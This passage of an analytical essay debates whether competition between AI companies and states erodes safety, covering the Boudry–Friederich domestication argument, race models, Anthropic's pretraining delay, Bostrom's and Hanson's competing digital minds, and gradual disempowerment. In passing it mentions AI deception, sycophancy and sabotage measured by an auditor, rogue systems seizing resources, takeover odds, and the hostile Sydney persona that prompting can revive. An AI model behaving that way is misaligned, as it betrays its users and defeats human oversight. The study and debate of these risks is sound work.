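Boudry and Friederich attach a large condition to this. Competition need not erode safety "provided that" the pressures on companies come from things like customers who want safety, strict regulation and liability laws. In aviation, customers supplied much of the pressure for safety because they were the ones who would die in a crash. Households buying electricity have no such stake in how carefully a distant reactor is run. In his 2025 essay, Boudry gives most of the credit for nuclear safety, apart from the technology itself, to public fear of radiation, which he thinks produced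 regulations so strict that reactors became slow and expensive to build. If he is right, politics forced safety on the nuclear industry, and this example gives little reason to expect competing companies to provide safety unprompted.

### Harm to outsiders

AI companies do have commercial reasons to prevent some harms. A business will stop paying for an agent that deletes its files. But the comparison with airline passengers fails when most of the victims aren't customers. If somebody uses an AI model to make a biological weapon, most of the people harmed will never have bought anything from the developer, and its customers may have been happy with the product.

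Liability can make a company pay for harm to outsiders, but only up to what the company is worth. Suppose that releasing a model would earn a company $10 billion and carry a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion. But if the company is worth $500 billion, its own expected loss is only $5 billion, so the release still looks profitable. After a large enough catastrophe, there might also be nobody left to sue. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness but rejects the view that liability is enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him and agrees, because a company's incentives do not match the harm it could do.

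Regulators could fill the gap, as they did for reactors, but Boudry and Friederich argue that AI may be harder to regulate. Engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, such as a loss of coolant that melts the core, and can check for each. Governments trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons can watch a few critical steps, such as uranium enrichment. Advanced AI has far more uses and so could cause catastrophe in many more ways. Their examples include bioweapons, concentration of political power, and rogue systems that seize computing power and energy, and they add that there may be risks nobody has thought of.

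Boudry and Friederich accept that AI's wide range of uses may make it hard to regulate into safety, but they see no reason why this range would favour selfish systems. They argue that developers, testers and regulators will examine systems with many uses against many different requirements, all of them with at least some foresight. This is a fair argument about selfishness, but unselfish systems could still be unsafe. Boudry and Friederich say something similar about crops, noting that breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes even though their selection was not blind.

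Boudry was more direct when writing for general readers in 2025. He conceded that rivals racing to develop a powerful technology may be tempted to compromise on safety and release dangerous, untested products. But he still found it implausible that they would create selfish AI by accident in the way Hendrycks describes. With this concession, his position is compatible with everything in *Racing to the Precipice*.

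### Rivalry between states

Aviation and nuclear power became safe under governments that could ground an airline or close a reactor. No authority has similar power over the United States and China, and an army developing AI weapons has no customers to lose. Boudry answers that even under these conditions nobody would select for selfishness. A government may want robots that kill whomever it chooses, but it would not want them to kill their makers for getting in the way. He thinks even hostile states such as Russia or China would be badly served by AI that ignored its instructions and pursued its own desires.

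Boudry is very likely right about what governments want. But every team in the race model also wants an AI that works, and none gains from a disaster. When enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the teams still accept a 70% chance of disaster because the alternative is to let a hated rival win. A state could likewise deploy an AI that it only partly trusts, even if it sincerely prefers an obedient one.

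### Competition and alignment since 2025

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that precautions always slow a team down. In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Rinehart (2026) argues that competition has instead pushed companies to make their models more aligned. He writes that the pressure to release new models has also given them powerful incentives to build better alignment tools.

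Rinehart's main evidence comes from Petri, an automated auditor that puts an AI model through realistic multi-turn conversations designed to draw out deception, sycophancy, sabotage and other bad behaviour. A separate model then scores the result. During 2025 the scores for misaligned behaviour fell substantially at Anthropic, and Google and OpenAI also made significant progress. Rinehart names Elon Musk's xAI as the exception. Boudry cites the article in his essay on the brooms and calls the trend "domestication working as advertised."

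The improvement is good evidence that companies can make their models behave better while competing hard, which would be surprising if competition simply made standards collapse. It is weaker evidence that competition caused the improvement. xAI faced the same competition but did not improve in the same way, so something else must also have mattered, perhaps the priorities of each company's leaders.

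A low Petri score also doesn't necessarily mean a low risk of catastrophe. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, values Petri because it gives his team a number to improve. But customers tend to notice and dislike some of the behaviours that Petri tests for, such as sycophancy and deception, so companies have a commercial reason to reduce them. They have less commercial reason to spend money on preventing thieves from stealing a model and using it against other people.

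Rinehart doesn't claim that the trend is bound to continue. He borrows the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's idea that nobody knows in advance what will be safe, so society has to find out by trying things and correcting mistakes. Air travel became safer similarly, as each crash investigation made another crash less likely. The method works only if society survives its mistakes and has time between them to make corrections. Rinehart says it is an open question whether the corrections can keep pace with more capable models.

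### Anthropic's training delay

Amodei thinks competition can both harm and improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he warned that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom and called on companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he described how a "Race to the Top" can counteract such a race. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to explain their choice to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to use it, and that staying there encourages everyone else to go faster.

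In the November essay, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the passage. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its parameters from theft. Amodei says no incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on the post wondered whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs.

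If Amodei's account of the delay is accurate, competition does not force every company to move as fast as it can. This supports Boudry's argument, since the people doing the selecting still had some freedom to choose. It is also roughly what the race model predicts for a leader, which can give up some of its lead to work on safety, but only as much as the gap to its rivals allows.

The delay may also have slowed Anthropic very little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates from its model that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining is delayed. The estimate measures only lost speed, so six weeks of security work could still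 be worthwhile. But if Anthropic loses only a few days, it has not yet shown that it would give up a significant lead.

Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones, and Amodei proposes that the law require all companies to wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by about four months. The delays are this short because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain an extra year or two.

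A company acting alone is unlikely to go much further. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways for everyone to slow down together. The signatories work under this pressure and describe a multipolar trap, though their signatures don't measure how strong the pressure is.

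Amodei wants legislation that binds all American companies at once, and talks with China. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would have the United States pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing, which is also the leader's best strategy in *Racing to the Precipice*.

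## Competing digital minds and the gradual loss of human influence

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race ends when one team builds its AI. But competition could continue afterward, among the digital minds or among firms and governments that use AI to replace people. Some writers fear that people would then lose most of what they value, or their influence over events, even if no AI ever plots against them.

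### Bostrom's two futures

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the race model, had described a competition of this kind nine years earlier. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004), he imagines that people learn to upload human minds to computers, where the minds can copy themselves. He describes two ways this could go badly.

In the first scenario, uploads learn to split minds into modules and trade them. An upload that needs to do its accounts buys time on an arithmetic module and no longer needs to know arithmetic. Later it hires an executive module to make its personal decisions. Uploads that insist on doing everything themselves are less efficient and are gradually outcompeted. The most efficient arrangement of modules might look nothing like a human mind, and it might not be conscious. If it isn't, the result would be a rich and technologically advanced society with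 nobody in it to enjoy the wealth. Bostrom objects to a world in which none of the machines can feel anything, though not to machines replacing biological humans.

In the second future the minds stay conscious but do nothing except work. Humans enjoy jokes, games, art and friendship because a taste for such things helped their ancestors, but it may not help a digital worker. Some biologists explain apparently useless behaviour as a costly signal, like the peacock's tail, which only a fit bird can maintain. Bostrom doubts that art would survive among uploads for this reason, since they would not need to attract mates and an auditor could inspect their abilities directly.

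He argues that nobody has good grounds for confidence that evolution will keep producing things worth having, though he does not predict either future. If evolution is heading somewhere bad, he thinks society could change what success depends on, for instance by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that still enjoy life. But a country that did this alone would become less productive than its rivals and eventually lose out to them. Only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, could keep such a policy going. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, or even a shared moral code that people reliably enforced.

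### Whether blind selection is fading

Boudry and Friederich end their paper with a very different picture of the long run, suggesting that blind selection is losing its influence on the planet. Humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the total weight of mammals, and people partly control how the livestock evolve. Birth rates and infant deaths have fallen in many countries, which removes much of the surplus of young that natural selection acts on. People also deliberately revise their laws and languages, which earlier generations mostly let drift. If intelligence has already weakened natural selection this much, greater intelligence should weaken it further. Boudry and Friederich see no reason why superintelligent AIs that could plan their own evolution would submit to a "bumbling process of blind and unguided evolution." They call these thoughts tentative and speculative.

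Bostrom expects the same fall in birth rates to be temporary. He argues that people have small families because their evolved desires have not caught up with contraception. They want sex and want to raise children, but few want as many descendants as possible. Given enough time, selection would favour people who do. Uploads could also reproduce much faster than humans, and their population might double within days. The present escape from natural selection could therefore be brief, ending when population growth again outruns economic growth.

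The two papers also differ about what intelligent planning can achieve. Suppose two societies of digital minds start equal in size. One spends part of its income on art and leisure and grows by 8% a year, while the other reinvests everything and grows by 10%. The second is about six times as large as the first after a century and 39 times as large after two, when the first society's share of the total has fallen from a half to 2.5%. This can happen even if both societies planned every detail of their development and the first foresaw its decline from the start.

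Selection between these societies is blind by Boudry and Friederich's own standard, because nobody decides which of them expands. AIs could therefore design their successors very well and still have no control over the outcome of the competition. Boudry and Friederich do not consider this case. They write as if AIs in general would be "masters of their own fate", which is plausible for a single AI or a united group but much less so for rivals. But this competition rewards growth, so it need not produce AI that is selfish in their sense, since a society of obedient machines could grow just as fast for its owners.

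Superintelligent rivals might be better than people at making agreements. Bostrom suggests that advanced minds could prove to one another that they had permanently committed to an alliance. He counts an alliance that stable as a kind of singleton.

The word "only" in his claim about singletons is still too strong. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, lists three things that could each stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination between many parties, and a strong advantage for defenders. The last requires no agreement. If the slower society in the example could defend its territory with few resources, it could go on making art indefinitely, although its rival might take all unclaimed resources. Bostrom would still count that as a disaster, because those resources could have supported better lives.

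Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition leads to a world that almost no one would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but an acre of crops supported more people, so farming societies tended to win fights over land. Agriculture spread without anyone planning it, even though the farmers were capable of planning a harvest. If competition will decide the future unless one of the three safeguards exists, the risk is at least the chance that all three fail to arise. That chance is one in eight if each safeguard has an even chance of arising when the ones before it have failed. These figures are only an illustration, but they show how confident someone would have to be about at least one safeguard to dismiss the risk.

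### Hanson's em economy

The economist Robin Hanson described a future of competing digital minds in much more detail in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. An em is a software emulation of a particular human brain. Others can copy an em and put it to work. Hanson chose ems because much is already known about how human brains behave, which makes a world of ems easier to predict than a world of unfamiliar AI.

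His central economic argument is that cheap copying drives wages down towards the cost of running an em. Suppose an accountant em costs $5 an hour to run and earns $50. Anyone with the right to copy it gains $45 an hour from the second copy and a little less from the third, since each new accountant pushes the wage down. Copying remains profitable until the wage falls close to $5. Then suppose another em does the same work twice as fast for the same running cost. It can charge half as much for each job, so the slower em can no longer cover its costs, and soon nearly all accountants are copies of the faster one. Bostrom had reached the same conclusion about the wages of uploads, and he added that a welfare system could not rescue them, because a government that guaranteed every upload an income and let uploads copy themselves freely would soon go bankrupt.

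Ems are a difficult case for Boudry's argument that AI systems lack the persistent drives of evolved creatures. An em would have all of those drives because it would be a copy of a brain that has them. Boudry and Friederich make a similar point about aliens: even if another species had designed them, the chain of designers would almost certainly lead back to natural selection, so the aliens might well share human vices unless they had entirely left their origins behind. An em would have a more direct link to natural selection, since it would be copied from an evolved brain.

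Whether ems would be domesticated depends on who controls the copying. Companies that owned the ems could copy the most docile workers. If ems controlled their own copying, each could think carefully before making a copy, but the ems most willing to copy themselves and accept low wages would still come to fill the economy.

Being domesticated offers an em little reassurance. Boudry's argument concerns the danger that AI poses to people, but ems are themselves people, or very like them. Assadi observes that digital minds might become better workers by taking more joy in their work or by becoming more afraid of underperforming. An employer who cares only about output has no reason to prefer joy to fear.

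Hanson doesn't see this future as a catastrophe. In Info-Tech's *Robin Hanson*, an interview recorded about ten years after the book, he calls his picture of the em world "pretty positive" and says that many readers took it for a dystopia. He thinks they disliked it partly because it matched nobody's utopia and was full of capitalism. Because human values have changed so much over history, he doesn't insist that the future share his. He wants civilisation to grow very large, as long as its members find their lives about as meaningful as most humans ever have. He still thinks ems have a substantial chance of being the first human-level AI, but he now fears that their era will arrive later than he had hoped.

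Hanson also expects AI of some kind to run the world eventually, just as farmers replaced foragers and industrial societies replaced farmers, and he advises people to join the new world as best they can. In an older interview, Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, he put the chance of a sudden AI takeover at less than 1%. He reasoned that if there were a million powerful AIs, each would have to avoid angering all the rest. Hanson therefore sees the competition that Bostrom wants a singleton to restrain as protection against any one AI getting its way.

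Competition does not guarantee even Hanson's modest standard. Competition rewards output, so contented ems will last only if contentment helps them work or at least doesn't hinder them. Ems begin with human minds, which is some reason for hope in the early years, but the futures Bostrom describes become possible again once engineers can edit those minds.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose their influence without uploads or superintelligence. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that the economy, the state and culture serve human interests partly because they cannot run without people. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also influence them simply by being needed, which is easy to overlook because the systems have always needed people. Both kinds of influence weaken if AI can do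 the work instead.

The economic argument starts from consumers' dependence on wages. American consumers account for about 70% of the country's spending, and wages make up about 60% of its income. Shops stock coffee because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because somebody needs their labour. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and people moved to others, but AI might take over nearly all tasks. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete, so early wage growth could be misleading.

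Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator depends on police who might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI companies to one funded by oil, which has less need to listen to its citizens. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil for decades and is still a democracy, so needing taxpayers cannot be the only thing that keeps a government responsive. But Norway had democratic institutions before it had oil, and it still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and army, whereas a state run by AI would not need its citizens for either.

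Kulveit and colleagues object to the obvious remedy, having the state share out the wealth that AI creates, because it would make people dependent on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. They expect competition to keep human influence declining, because companies and countries that keep people in charge of decisions will lose to those that don't. This is a multipolar trap, and people may be caught in it even if they all see what is coming.

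None of this requires a selfish or disobedient AI, because each system can do exactly what its owner asks while society drifts away from what people want. Boudry cites the engineer Eric Drexler's observation that AI products are increasingly loose collections of specialised models with no lasting, unified entity behind them. That makes a robot rebellion harder to imagine, but such a collection can still replace an accounts department.

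Gradual disempowerment is therefore compatible with nearly everything Boudry says about the character of AI, but much harder to reconcile with his central premise that people will keep doing the selecting. Boudry and Friederich write that consumers' preferences are the main selective pressure in a market. Consumers can apply that pressure only while they have money to spend. If AI systems earn most of the income, or decide how companies spend it, ordinary people's preferences will shape the next generation of AI less and less. A few owners might still control everything, in which case the systems would remain domesticated, but most of humanity would have no say in which traits were selected. Or the owners might let AI choose new systems because it chooses better, and human control would then be mainly formal. Boudry and Friederich count concentration of power among the dangers of AI but do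 not ask how it would affect domestication.

The two papers disagree more directly about culture. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as variants that compete to spread. Until now every idea has needed human hosts, so one that destroyed its hosts tended to disappear with them. An idea that AI systems can also store and pass on is not limited in this way. Their example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Journalists and users wrote about Sydney, their writing entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

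Sydney did little harm, and developers now usually adjust their products to keep it from appearing. This fits Boudry and Friederich's view that people increasingly manage their culture on purpose. But Sydney was a single notorious character whose bad behaviour was obvious. It would be harder to manage millions of AI-written songs and arguments and friendships with AIs, many of which people would like.

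*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines Kulveit and colleagues' account and a similar one by Kasirzadeh, and objects that such accounts assume, openly or not, that AI will progress without interruption. The objection is serious because people lose their leverage only if AI can replace them almost everywhere. If progress stalled while hospitals, courts and armies still needed human staff, those people could still strike or refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues build the assumption into their simplified model of wages, in which the share of work that only humans can do falls to zero within a fixed time. Their wider argument doesn't require uninterrupted progress, because AI could reach the same point after several pauses. A pause would help mainly if people used it to protect their influence while they still had some.

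### Pets and cattle

Boudry comes closest to this worry in his exchange with the economics writer Noah Smith. In a footnote to his essay on the brooms, Boudry reports Smith's suggestion that people may end up as AI's pets instead of domesticating it, and says he has disputed it. His later essay gives a reason to reject the idea if it means that AI would want to keep people as pets. Boudry writes that without a request from somebody, today's systems would "sit there impassively until the end of time."

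In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, Smith (2026) worries about AI's power as well as its goals. He recalls that his rabbit once bit him by accident and left a small wound. A tiger making the same mistake would have killed him. People generally keep pets weaker than themselves so that they can train them and, if necessary, hold them down. He argues that humans are about to live beside something more intelligent than themselves for the first time in recorded history. Boudry can fairly reply that a language model lacks a tiger's predatory instincts. But Smith's example is an accidental bite, and a powerful animal can be dangerous to live with even if it means no harm.

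A pet also has an owner who wanted one, but Kulveit and colleagues compare people in their most extreme economic scenario to cattle on an industrial farm, which live off systems they neither understand nor influence. Boudry's point about motives does not apply to this comparison, because the systems that feed and house people could keep doing so without wanting anything. The important question would be whether people could still change how those systems were run, or survive if they refused to take part.
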